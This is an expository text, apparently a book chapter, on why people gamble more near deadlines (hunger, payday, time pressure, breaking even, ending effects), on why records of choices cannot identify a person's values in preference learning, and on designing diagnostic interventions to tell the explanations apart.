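### Hunger and gambling for money

A hungry person needs food more, but hunger might also change how she gambles for money. Symmonds, Emmanuel and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making under Risk in Humans* by controlling when people ate. According to Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, Symmonds and colleagues found that people became more risk-averse about money as a meal made them fuller.

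Levy and colleagues tested 55 people twice, once straight after lunch and once after four hours without food or drink. In most trials, participants chose between a small sure reward of money, snacks or water and a chance of a larger one. They had to stay in the laboratory for two hours afterwards, with nothing to eat or drink except what they had won.

On average, participants chose the lottery 49 percent of the time when they were hungry and thirsty, and 45 percent after lunch. For money, the researchers summarized the group's choices with the utility function *x*ᵅ, where *α* was 0.59 after lunch and 0.65 when participants were hungry and thirsty. One of the lotteries was a 13 percent chance of $50. With these values of *α*, it is worth as much as a sure $1.57 after lunch and $2.17 when hungry. The alternative was a sure $2, so a typical participant would switch to the lottery when hungry.

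People shifted in both directions, which the average does not show. Levy and colleagues fitted a line relating each person's choices in the two sessions. It predicts that someone who chose the lottery 20 percent of the time after lunch would choose it about 36 percent of the time when deprived, and that someone who chose it 80 percent of the time would drop to about 67 percent. Participants' choices were closer together when they were deprived, and no more random. Measurement error makes some movement towards the middle inevitable, as with the woman who repeated the gambling task, but error alone would leave participants equally spread out in both sessions.

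The need to meet a requirement does not explain this pattern well. Participants could not spend their winnings on food during the two hours in the laboratory, so taking risks with money could not relieve their immediate hunger. The budget rule also does not predict that hungry people who already like gambling will become more cautious.

Later results have been mixed. Van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2023), in *Gambling on an empty stomach*, tested 32 people and found that hunger changed their preferences when they had to learn the odds, but not when the researchers stated them. Levy and colleagues, by contrast, had found an effect with stated odds. Geysen, Brands and colleagues (2026), in *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, found no credible evidence that desacyl-ghrelin, a form of a hormone involved in appetite, affected risk-taking or the related brain activity.

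A missed lunch is therefore unlikely to explain a large change in how someone gambles for money. Hunger is also easy to check for, because its effect should disappear after a meal even if the target and deadline stay the same. If Ruth still pursues the new client after lunch, the observer can look for another cause.

### Running short before payday

Suppose a household has $300, owes $400 in rent on Friday, and gets paid the following Monday. It is in much the same position as a bird near dusk, and an even chance of winning or losing $100 by Friday may be worth taking. If the rent is due on Tuesday instead, the household is just as poor on Friday but has no such reason to gamble. If households' values stay the same, we should therefore expect them to take more risk before a bill they can't otherwise pay, but not before every payday.

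In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016), Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang randomly assigned low-income American households to take an online survey either before or after payday. The households surveyed before payday had less money available and were spending less, but they took neither more nor less risk in the survey's gambles and did no worse on tests of cognitive function.

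The same households were more eager to receive money sooner, but they showed no such impatience about when to do tasks that required effort. If they had become more impatient in general, both kinds of choice should have shifted, so a simpler explanation is that they needed cash.

Mika Akesaka, Peter Eibich, Chie Hanaoka and Hitoshi Shigeoka reached a different conclusion in *Temporal Instability of Risk Preference among the Poor* (2021). Using US Social Security payment dates, they found that risk preferences did change around payday among poor people who relied heavily on those payments. They found similar evidence in Japan. They thought the change might be due to worse mental health and a sense of being worse off than other people, but not to poorer thinking before payday.

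The two studies looked at different people, and those who depend on a single monthly payment may have the least to fall back on. That would also fit Salamanca and colleagues' finding that low-income Americans were an exception to the stability they saw in rich countries. But neither result shows that people were gambling to meet a requirement. To test that, a researcher would need to know what each household owed, when it was due, and whether any winnings would arrive in time.

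A household that is gambling to make the rent should be interested only in gambles that pay out before the rent is due, since later winnings can't help pay it on time. If its members become more willing to gamble for money they won't receive until next month, stress or low mood is a better explanation. An observer of Ruth's sales would have to ask about her rent, since a private bill could make her take risks that her quota doesn't justify.

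### Too little time to think

Researchers call a lack of time to think about a choice "time pressure". A person can have only seconds to choose even when her deadline is distant, or all afternoon when it is this week. Time pressure can change how often she gambles without changing what she wants, by making her choices less consistent.

Suppose a woman values a gamble at $1 less than a sure amount. She usually takes the sure amount but sometimes picks the gamble by mistake. With a term for noise added, the preference-learning formula from earlier gives the probability that she gambles as

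P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*D*/*ξ*)),

where *D* is the value of the gamble minus the value of the sure amount, here −1, and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) measures how noisy her choices are. If *ξ* is 0.62, she gambles 17 percent of the time. If it rises to 0.89, she gambles 24 percent of the time, although she values both options exactly as before. When the gamble is worth $1 more than the sure amount, the same extra noise makes her gamble less, 76 percent of the time instead of 83.

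Those two values of *ξ* come from four experiments with about 1,700 people. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. Participants chose between a sure gain and an even chance of a larger gain or nothing, and made similar choices about losses. Some had at most 7 seconds for each choice, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering.

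| | Gambled when hurried | Gambled when made to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 61% | 67% |
| Losses | 53% | 46% |

Hurried participants were also less consistent. Depending on the experiment, 17 to 29 percent of them contradicted themselves as the sure amount changed, compared with 3 to 15 percent of those who waited. Even after allowing for this noise, Kirchler and colleagues estimated that hurried participants were more risk-averse about gains and more risk-prone about losses.

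Waiting, rather than hurrying, may have caused the difference for losses. In the last experiment, a third group could take as much time as they liked. They gambled on 45 percent of the choices about losses, the same as the hurried group, while those who had to wait gambled on 40 percent. This suggests that waiting made people more cautious than usual and that hurrying made little difference.

Results from other experiments differ on the direction of the effect. In *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* (Lin and Jia, 2023), 38 students chose between a small and a large bet, each with an equal chance of winning or losing the stake. They chose the large bet more often when they had one second to decide than when they had two or three. Kirchler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Martin Kocher and colleagues in which time pressure reduced risk-taking over losses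 and had no effect on risk-taking over gains.

Noise can't explain everything that people do in a hurry. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022), 99 people chose repeatedly among four options and learned from the results. In some rounds they had only 0.4 seconds for each choice. Noise alone should have made their choices more varied in those rounds, but they repeated the same option more often. When all four options had the same average payoff, they were also less drawn to the most variable one. They may have disliked risk more when hurried, or they may have stopped trying to learn about the uncertain options, since choosing an option in this game also taught them something about it.

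In 2021, Sebastian Olschewski and Jörg Rieskamp distinguished between the effects of time pressure on a person's consistency, risk preference and strategy. Someone in a hurry might, for example, ignore the odds and pick the option with the largest prize. She would look risk-prone and quite consistent, but she would have changed how she chooses and not necessarily her values. In a model that allows only for noise and risk preference, this would appear as a new risk preference.

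A simple way to check for time pressure is to give the person longer to think while keeping the target and deadline the same. The extra time should change gambling that results from haste, but not gambling that is needed to reach the target. However, working out what a target requires also takes time, so a player who gambles more sensibly after a pause may have had the target in mind all along and been unable to do the arithmetic quickly enough. Whether her choices come closer to the best plan therefore matters more than whether she gambles more or less.

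### Trying to break even

People often judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, such as what they started with or what they expected. This is a central idea of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. In a standard version, a gain of *z* has a value of *z*ᵃ and a loss of *z* has a value of −*λz*ᵇ. The powers *a* and *b* are below 1, which makes people risk-averse about gains and risk-prone about losses. The number *λ* is above 1, so losses count for more than gains of the same size. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

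Kirchler and colleagues estimated *a* at about 0.91, *b* at about 0.81 and *λ* at about 1.4. Suppose a man with these values can bet $10 at a racetrack for a one in eleven chance of winning $100, so that on average he would break even. If he has just arrived, winning is worth 66 and losing is worth −9, so the bet is worth about −2.2 and he refuses it. If he is already $100 down and still measures gains and losses from the money he had that morning, winning would bring him back to zero. Going home now is worth −58.4 and betting is worth −57.3, so he bets.

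This man behaves as though he must recover the $100, although nothing requires him to and nothing bad happens if he fails. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found in 1990 that people who had lost money were often reluctant to gamble further, but were attracted to gambles that gave them a chance to break even.

Ruth might be using the quota itself as her reference point. She might then feel she was losing whenever she was below it, and take risks even without a bonus. Near the end of the quarter, this behaviour would look much like gambling for the bonus.

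The target game from earlier gives a way to tell them apart. A player who is 3 points short with three rounds left can reach the target for certain by taking the safe point each time. But if she looks only one round ahead and treats the target as her reference point, she will gamble and risk missing it. The safe option leaves her 2 points short, which has a value of −1.75*λ* if *b* is 0.81, while the gamble leaves her either 1 or 3 points short, which averages −1.72*λ*. Someone who gambles when she is behind but still has time to reach the target safely is therefore more likely to be avoiding a feeling of loss than trying to meet a requirement.

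An old result that should no longer matter can also help. If Ruth's contract starts again from zero each quarter and she takes more risks because the last quarter went badly, her quota can't be the reason. Rewording an option from "keep 70" to "lose 30" is also useful, because it changes the reference point but not the requirement.

### Why the budget rule doesn't justify prospect theory

The curve that prospect theory describes, like the S-curve of a bird before dusk, is convex below some point and concave above it. In 2008 Rose McDermott, James Fowler and Oleg Smirnov proposed that this kind of foraging could explain how people came to have the preferences that prospect theory describes. If so, a wish to break even might be a sensible response to requirements that our ancestors faced.

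Alasdair Houston, Tim Fawcett, Dave Mallpress and John McNamara objected in 2014 that attempts to connect the two theories had been too simple and had not deepened understanding of human or animal choices. The bird that needs 10 units by dusk shows some of the difficulties. The point where its curve changes from convex to concave depends on how much time is left, not on what the bird had that morning or has now, whereas people in experiments on prospect theory usually take their present position as the reference point.

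The bird's curve doesn't make losses count for more than gains, either. With 6 units and four hours left, the bird has a 0.5 chance of surviving. One more unit raises this to 0.69 and one fewer lowers it to 0.31, so the gain and the loss matter equally. Under prospect theory with *λ* at 1.4, losing one unit would matter 1.4 times as much as gaining one.

Other foraging models differ even in the general shape, since an animal that can starve at any moment may do best to play safe when its reserves are low. A more complicated environment might still favour something like prospect theory, but the budget rule alone does not. A designer therefore shouldn't treat evidence of one as evidence of the other. The two can imply opposite choices for someone who is behind, and only the budget rule depends on how much time she has left.

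### The last race of the day

Several older studies of American racetracks reported that people bet more on long shots in the last race of the day. The usual explanation was that most bettors had lost money by then and wanted to win it back. On this account, the last race is a kind of deadline for breaking even.

Craig McKenzie and colleagues tested this explanation with three laboratory experiments in *Are Longshots Only for Losers?* (2016). Participants chose between a favourite and a long shot in each of several rounds. They chose the long shot more often in the last round, as the racetrack studies had suggested. But they did so regardless of how much they had won or lost so far, seemingly because they wanted an exciting finish.

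Cai Xing and colleagues reported a similar "ending effect" in 2019. People took more risk in the last round of a series of investment decisions, and the researchers attributed this to a wish for an emotionally rewarding ending. If they are right, knowing that a round is the last can lead people to take more risk even when they have no target to reach.

A taste for exciting endings is hard to distinguish from the budget rule, because both can predict that someone will play safe until the last round and then gamble. A player in the target game who is 2 points short should do that. The predictions differ for a player who is 1 point short with one round left. She can reach the target for certain by playing safe, so if she gambles, she isn't doing it to reach the target. Similarly, if Ruth had already earned her bonus and still pursued a long shot on the last day of the quarter, that would suggest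 a taste for exciting endings.

Such a taste could be stable. Someone who has always liked to end an evening at the casino with a large bet hasn't changed her values when she makes one tonight. A system that saw only her earlier bets tonight might infer that she had, but it could check by looking at how her previous evenings ended.

### What each cause predicts

More than one of these causes can operate at once. Ruth may need the new client to earn her bonus and also enjoy the drama of a last-minute deal. If so, lowering her quota would reduce her gambling without ending it. The table gives the prediction for each cause acting alone, starting with someone who is behind and has begun to gamble near a deadline. Each column changes one thing and keeps the others the same.

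| Cause | The target becomes easy to reach safely | The deadline moves back, leaving time to reach the target safely | The person has longer to think about each choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values and a requirement | She stops gambling | She stops gambling for now | She keeps gambling, and follows the best plan more closely |
| A lasting change in values | She keeps gambling | She keeps gambling | She keeps gambling |
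| Hunger | Her gambling changes only when she eats | Her gambling changes only when she eats | Little change, unless she eats meanwhile |
| A bill due before payday | She keeps gambling if she still can't pay the bill | She stops only if the bill is also postponed | She keeps gambling if it could pay the bill in time |
| Time pressure | She keeps choosing erratically or by a shortcut | No change if each choice is still hurried | Her choices become more consistent, and she may gamble more or less |
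| A wish to break even | She keeps gambling while she feels behind | She keeps gambling while she feels behind | She may gamble somewhat less |
| The ending effect | She still gambles in the last round | She waits and gambles in the new last round | Probably little change |

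## What a record of past choices cannot show

To tell these causes apart, an observer has to change something, such as the target or the deadline, and see what the person does. A preference-learning system often can't do that and has only a record of what people chose in the circumstances they happened to face. Even if the record were long enough to show exactly how likely Ruth was to gamble in every situation she met, both explanations could still fit.

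### A formula that fits every record

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions could produce a given pattern of choices. They assumed a model of noisy choice common in preference learning, in which a person takes each action with a probability proportional to e^*Q*. Here *Q* is the reward for the action plus the expected value of the position it leads to. With two options, the model is the earlier formula that compares two scores. A person who chooses this way maximizes her expected rewards plus a bonus for unpredictability, so her noisy choices still count as optimal.

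Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for someone who faces a deadline and whose rewards may change from one step to the next. Any pattern of choices that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward function

*r*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = log πₜ(*a*|*s*) + νₜ(*s*) − γE[νₜ₊₁(*s*′)].

Here *r*ₜ(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, and πₜ(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the person takes that action. The logarithm is natural. The next state is *s*′, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks future rewards (at 1 they count in full). The function ν (nu) gives the value of being in a given state at a given step. It is zero after the last step, but otherwise the observer can choose it freely. Each choice of ν gives a different reward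 function, so infinitely many reward functions fit the record.

The formula works because adding the value of the next position, γE[νₜ₊₁(*s*′)], to the reward cancels the last term. This leaves *Q* = log π + ν, so e^*Q* is π multiplied by e^ν. Since e^ν is the same for every action in that state, the person takes each action with probability π, as in the record.

In the simplest case, ν is zero everywhere, so the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. A player who gambles with probability 0.9 at the deadline then gets a reward of −0.11 for gambling and −2.30 for playing safe.

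Suppose this player is in the target game, is 2 points short, and actually cares only about reaching the target, which is worth 4.39 to her. In the last round, gambling is worth half of that, about 2.20, and playing safe is worth nothing. The noisy-choice rule then gives her a 0.9 chance of gambling. With two rounds left, her position is worth 4.50 if she plays safe and 3.70 on average if she gambles (these figures include the bonus for unpredictability), so she gambles with probability 0.31. Her values are the same in both rounds, but the formula also provides an account in which they change:

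| 2 points short | Two rounds left | One round left |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of playing safe | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Probability of gambling | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Reward for playing safe, with ν at zero | −0.37 | −2.30 |
| Reward for gambling, with ν at zero | −1.17 | −0.11 |

Only the differences between rewards matter here. On this account, the player doesn't care about the target. She prefers playing safe by 0.80 with two rounds left, then prefers gambling by about 2.20 one round later. A change in her values would explain the record perfectly, although we know that her values did not change.

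Other choices of ν give stranger accounts. Suppose the observer sets ν to 5 for being 2 points short in the last round. The rewards for both actions in that position rise by 5, which doesn't affect the choice between them. But the position is now more attractive, so the rewards for earlier actions that can lead to it have to fall to keep her choices the same. Gambling with two rounds left leads there half the time, so its reward drops by 2.5, to −3.67. In this account, the player enjoys being behind at the end but hates the gamble that might put her there. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones.

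Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The earlier table for the target game had 18 positions, each a combination of points short and rounds left. Each position has two options, so there are 36 rewards to find, but the record provides only 18 independent numbers, the probability of gambling in each position. That leaves 18 numbers undetermined, one value of ν for each position.

More data of the same kind can't help, because the result holds even when the observer knows every probability exactly. It wouldn't help if the player made no errors, either. Cao and colleagues note that a reward function that gives every action the same reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

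### Putting the deadline into the state

Even if we include the points needed and the rounds left in the state description and require that the reward function never change, many reward functions still fit the record. One of them, as with Ruth's quota, is a single reward for reaching the target.

A reward function over such states is a table with an entry for every combination of points short, rounds left and action. A designer who puts no limits on the entries can copy in the numbers from the "changed values" account, with −0.37 and −1.17 under "two rounds left" and −2.30 and −0.11 under "one round left". The player's values are then fixed only in the sense that the table never changes, because its entries describe someone who likes playing safe in one round and gambling in the next. Fitting Ruth's record with a "fixed" reward of this kind therefore doesn't show whether her values changed.

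A record of several quarters could count against a single lasting change of values if Ruth goes back to safe deals after each deadline. But it wouldn't show whether she takes the long shots for the bonus or for an exciting finish.

Cao and colleagues prove that a record can determine a reward function that is constant over time, apart from an added constant, if the person's options are varied enough and the value of the final position is known. Future rewards matter less as the deadline approaches, so changes in her behaviour help to separate immediate rewards from future ones. This is possible only if there is some number of steps after which she could be in any state. A state that includes the number of rounds left can't meet this condition. After two steps of a three-round game, for example, there is always exactly one round left, so she can't be in any state with two or three. She also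 never faces the same state at two different distances from the deadline, so the record loses the comparison that made a constant reward informative.

### The restriction that does the work

The hypothesis of "fixed values" is testable only if the designer restricts where rewards can occur. In the target game, the natural restriction is to allow a reward only for the final outcome. If reaching the target is worth some amount *B* and nothing else matters, there is one unknown number instead of 36.

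Some patterns of choices would rule out the restricted model. If *B* is positive, a player who is 2 points short will gamble more than half the time in the last round and less than half the time with two rounds left. If *B* is negative, she will gamble less than half the time in the last round. So if she gambles 90 percent of the time in both rounds, no value of *B* fits her choices, and the hypothesis is wrong. Because the model can be ruled out in this way, a good fit is some evidence for the hypothesis.

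However, the restriction is an assumption the designer adds to the record. The choices of the player who gambles with probabilities 0.31 and 0.90 fit both the one-number account and the account in which her tastes change. We prefer the first because it is simpler and because we think people playing for a prize usually want the prize. That is very plausible in a laboratory game, but less so for Ruth, who might enjoy pursuing a new client or care about how narrowly she misses her quota. If she has always enjoyed the pursuit, a model with rewards only for final outcomes can explain her long shots only as the effect of the bonus or as error.

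Researchers have used other restrictions for similar reasons. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) favours sparse reward functions, which reward only a few of the possible moves (1 percent in one setting), because a convoluted reward function can make any behaviour look purposeful. Shehab and colleagues look for the reward function that changes the fewest times.

Many learners let rewards depend on states but not on actions, and this restriction does not always rule out an apparent taste for gambling. Some records are incompatible with such rewards, but in the target game the learner can reproduce the taste indirectly if each score in each round can have its own reward. Suppose the player loses 2.20 if she finishes exactly 1 point short, and no other result matters to her. When she is 2 points short in the last round, playing safe always leaves her 1 short and gambling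 never does, so she gambles with probability 0.9. The record looks as though she wants to reach the target, but she is only avoiding finishing 1 point short.

### Leaving out the running total

If the state records which options were available but not the score or the time left, rewards have fewer things to depend on. A designer might simplify the state this way to avoid these difficulties, but many attitudes to risk then can't be expressed with ordinary rewards.

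*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses the reward hypothesis, the popular view that all goals can be described as maximizing an expected total of rewards. Attitudes to risk are hard to describe this way because they concern the total. For a person whose utility is the square root of her money, the first $100 adds 10 to her utility and the second adds only about 4. But if the state doesn't include how much she already has, the reward for earning $100 has to be the same both times.

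Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result. Let *G*₁ be the discounted total of one reward function over a whole sequence of states and actions, and *G*₂ the total of another. If both rank all possible sequences in the same order, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, then

*G*₁ = *bG*₂ + *a*

for some constants *a* and *b*, with *b* positive. In other words, a designer can stretch or shift the total by changing the rewards, but can't bend it into a curve. Risk aversion and risk-proneness over the total require a curve. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard risk-averse utility functions can be written as an ordinary reward function. They give an intuitive reason as well. Some plan that depends only on the current state will always maximize an ordinary total, but whether a risk-averse person should take a gamble can depend on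 what she has already earned.

Thresholds cause a similar problem when a person has two aims. Suppose someone wants her average sales to reach a certain level and, once they do, cares only about her free time. Skalse and Abate show that, except in trivial cases, no single reward function ranks all her plans correctly. Ordinary rewards can only trade one aim against the other at a fixed rate.

A standard learner will therefore misdescribe such people. Suppose it is trained on equal numbers of choices that the player from the target game made with one and two rounds left, but its states include neither her score nor the number of rounds left. She then appears to face the same choice every time and to gamble about 60 percent of the time. The best-fitting reward function values gambling about 0.43 above playing safe, which implies that she is mildly fond of gambling. It will predict too much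 gambling with two rounds left and too little in the last round. If most of the data come from last rounds, the best fit will imply that she is very fond of gambling.

The proof covers discount factors of 0.5 or more, which includes almost all those used in practice. It concerns how a reward function ranks every possible plan. If a plan always takes the same action in the same state, an ordinary reward function can still make that one plan optimal by rewarding exactly those actions. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because a system rarely finds the best plan in a complicated environment, so the reward function must also rank imperfect plans correctly.

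A more important exception arises when the person can reach each state by only one route. The state then in effect contains her whole history, so a reward function can express any attitude to the total. Skalse and Abate object that building such a function would take detailed knowledge of the environment, and that it might not produce the same behaviour elsewhere. This objection is weaker for a sales quota, because the relevant history is mostly one number, Ruth's sales to date, which her firm already records.

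But once the state includes her sales and the time left, the system again needs a restriction on the rewards, because without one it can represent any aim.

### Different values or poor planning

So far, the observer has known that people pursue what they want with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function is then compatible with what Ruth does, because her planner might produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

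Scientists who face many possible explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They identify three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be. In Ruth's case they would be:

- Ruth wants nothing, and her planner produces her usual behaviour whatever the rewards are.
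- Ruth wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and her planner picks the most rewarding action.
- Ruth wants to avoid doing what she does in each situation, and her planner picks the least rewarding action.

Any explanation of Ruth's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. A programmer can turn that information into any of these three explanations by adding a few lines of code, so no other explanation can be much shorter than these.

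A fourth possibility comes from reversing any sensible explanation. Suppose Ruth wants her bonus and pursues it fairly well. Now reverse the reward function, so that she wants to miss the bonus, and the planner, so that she works against her own wishes exactly as well as the real Ruth works for hers. Her behaviour is identical, and the program that describes her grows by little more than two minus signs, so preferring the simpler explanation barely helps to distinguish what Ruth wants from its opposite.

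Observing someone in new circumstances doesn't remove this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that observing people with the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments can determine those rewards up to a constant, but only if the observer knows how they plan. The reversed Ruth behaves like the real one in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply. These "normative assumptions" are about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake.

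They also argue that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. People disagree about what counts as a mistake even in simple cases. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about what was rational in a well-known puzzle about risky choices, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side.

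Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the case only as a conjecture, and it is open to challenge. The true explanation may be complicated and still be the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If Ruth's behaviour comes from wanting things and pursuing them imperfectly, describing that process might be the shortest way to describe what she does. A similar argument would also seem to count against relying on simplicity in physics, since someone could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and add laws that do nothing. Yet physicists rely on simplicity with great success.

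The comparison with physics counts somewhat against the conjecture, but it does little to resolve the problem of the reversed explanation. The reversed Ruth and the real one give the same predictions, so either could be used to forecast her sales. But an assistant that tries to satisfy the reward function in the explanation will help her earn her bonus or help her miss it, depending on which explanation it uses.

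Another response is to learn people's systematic mistakes from data, an approach that *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examines. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one attempt as promising, in which the modelled planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the person's behaviour. This weakens the assumptions but doesn't remove them, because the learner still starts from the assumption that people are roughly competent.

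A person's mistakes can show what she wants if the observer knows which mistakes she makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two prizes near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her choice doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes better. A salesperson who overestimates her chances may likewise reveal which clients she most wants by pursuing them when she shouldn't. But an observer who doesn't know that she is too optimistic could conclude that she likes risk.

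People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that preferences inferred from choices mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Economists have proposed ways to filter out these other influences, but each depends on a judgement about which choices to disregard. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for largely assuming that behaviour reveals values without considering alternatives. That seems a fair description of common practice, though several of the clearest proofs of the limits of inferring values from behaviour come from researchers in the same field.

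A designer can rule out a Ruth who secretly wants to miss her bonus by assuming only that people usually act for their goals and not against them, which hardly anyone would dispute. The man at the racetrack who bets to win back his $100 is a harder case. He may care about going home even, in which case the bet serves his values, or he may care only about money and be making a mistake that he would regret tomorrow. Both explanations fit every bet he has made, and both are consistent with the assumption that people usually act for their goals.

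## Collecting choices that tell the explanations apart

An observer who can change a person's situation or ask her a question can collect choices that her past record doesn't contain. The most useful are diagnostic choices, those for which the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

In the target game, a player who is 2 points short with one round left will gamble if she wants the prize, because playing safe can't reach the target. She will also gamble if she has come to like risk. To find out which it is, the observer can give her an extra round or a free point. With an extra round, she can reach the target for certain by playing safe twice, while gambling first lowers her chance to 0.75. With a free point, one safe choice reaches the target, and a gamble has only a 0.5 chance. In both cases, she should play safe if she wants only the prize and still gamble if she has come to like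 risk.

Whether she gambles depends on how much she likes it. Suppose she still wants the prize, stops playing once she reaches the target, and gets enjoyment from each gamble worth a fraction *g* of the prize. After a free point, playing safe is worth 1 and gambling is worth 0.5 + *g*, so she gambles only if *g* is above one half. With an extra round, gambling first is worth 0.75 + 1.5*g*, because half the time she gets to gamble again, so she gambles if *g* is above one sixth. If *g* is one tenth, she plays safe in both tests and looks like someone whose values haven't changed.

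The observer can detect such a mild taste by using a position where both options give the same chance of reaching the target, such as 1 point short with two rounds left. Even a slight liking for risk should make a player gamble there. But a player who wants only the prize might also gamble, since it doesn't lower her chances, so the observer would need to see a consistent preference for gambling over many choices.

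### Six interventions and their costs

The same changes would work for Ruth. She has sold $940,000, so an extra week and a second $30,000 renewal would let her reach her quota safely. If her firm credited her with $30,000 or lowered the quota to $970,000, one renewal would be enough. The table lists these and other interventions, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Intervention | Main cost | If her values are fixed | If she has come to like risk |
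|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her to choose between sums of money, with no quota or deadline | A few minutes | She answers as she did early in the quarter | She gives riskier answers than before |
| Extend the deadline | A delay for the firm | She switches to renewals | She keeps pursuing long shots |
| Credit her with sales, or lower the quota | A bonus the firm might not have owed | She switches to renewals | She keeps pursuing long shots |
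| Raise the quota with plenty of time left | Ruth may lose a bonus she would have earned | She starts pursuing long shots | She pursues long shots before and after the rise |
| Offer gambles over something unrelated, such as travel time | Real stakes, and earlier answers to compare | She chooses as she did before | She chooses more riskily, if her new taste is general |
| Watch her early in the next quarter | Weeks of waiting | She goes back to renewals | She keeps pursuing long shots |

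Someone who chooses almost at random would pick about the same mix of options in every row. She would also often change her answer when the observer repeated a question.

The first question should involve at least three different amounts, such as a choice between a sure $10,000 and an even chance of $20,000 or nothing. With only two, as in Ruth's contract, the shape of her utility curve doesn't affect her choice. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) requires at least three outcomes for the same reason. Given that and some technical conditions, the paper proves that any two different attitudes to risk in its model lead to different decisions on at least one choice.

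Raising the target separates its effect from that of the deadline. A player who is 3 points short with three rounds left should play safe. If the observer adds a point to the target, the player should gamble, even though the deadline is no closer. Someone who gambles only for an exciting finish would have no reason to start so early. However, the extra point lowers the player's best chance of winning from 1 to 0.625. That may be acceptable in a game with small prizes, but it's hard to justify doing this to an employee just to learn about her.

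The observer can offer Ruth gambles over something unrelated to her work, such as travel time. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) suggests that an AI agent could ask its user to choose between two journeys. The first has a 0.4 chance of taking 14 hours and a 0.6 chance of taking 16. The second has a 0.4 chance of taking 8 hours and a 0.6 chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so someone who picks the second is risk-prone about travel time. Different measures of risk preference agree poorly, so the observer should compare Ruth's answer with her earlier answer to the same question, not with her behaviour at work.

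Waiting until the next quarter requires no interference, but the answer comes too late to help with the current choice and can be misleading. If the pressure of the last week gave Ruth a taste for risk that faded once the quarter ended, she would go back to renewals just as she would if her values had never changed. Only an intervention before the deadline could reveal such a temporary change in her values.

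An observer can also vary two possible causes independently in the same person. Wyszynski and Diederich tested each student under every combination of three point requirements and two time limits per choice (1 or 3 seconds). This separated the effect of needing points from the effect of having to hurry, but it took 624 trials per student.

### How much one choice is worth

Suppose that players of both kinds make the choice their values predict 90 percent of the time. After a free point, a player with fixed values plays safe with probability 0.9, and one who has come to like risk plays safe with probability 0.1. A safe choice is therefore nine times as likely if her values are fixed. By Bayes' rule,

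new odds = old odds × P(choice | fixed values) / P(choice | changed values).

The last fraction is the Bayes factor. One safe choice multiplies the odds on fixed values by 9, and two multiply them by 81. In the original position, both kinds of player gamble 90 percent of the time, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds stay the same no matter how many gambles the observer sees.

The table compares this with noisier players, who make the predicted choice only 70 percent of the time.

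| What the observer sees | Odds on fixed values multiplied by, at 90% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of choices in the original position | 1 | 1 |
| One safe choice after a free point | 9 | 2.3 |
| Two safe choices | 81 | 5.4 |
| Three safe choices | 729 | 12.7 |
| Two safe choices and one gamble | 9 | 2.3 |

At 70 percent, the observer needs six safe choices in a row to get beyond 81. In practice she will need more, because noisy players often make the opposite choice, which cancels an earlier one. On average, equally strong evidence takes about five times as many choices at 70 percent as at 90.

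The starting odds matter too. If the observer thought fixed values were four times as likely as changed values before the test, one safe choice at 90 percent would raise the odds to 36 to 1 in favour of fixed values. A gamble instead would shift the odds to 9 to 4 in favour of changed values, which is far from conclusive.

The original choices still help to rule out a player who chooses at random, because a player of either other kind is 1.8 times as likely to gamble as a random one. They also show how noisy her choices are. Both explanations predict that she will gamble in that position, so the observer can treat her safe choices there as errors.

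People usually make fewer errors when more is at stake, so an intervention's Bayes factor depends on the stakes. The noisy player in the previous section, who cared only about the prize, would play safe 90 percent of the time after a free point, when gambling halves her chance of the prize. With an extra round, gambling reduces her chance by only a quarter, and she would play safe 69 percent of the time. So the free point is the more reliable test for a strong taste for risk, while the extra round can detect a milder one.

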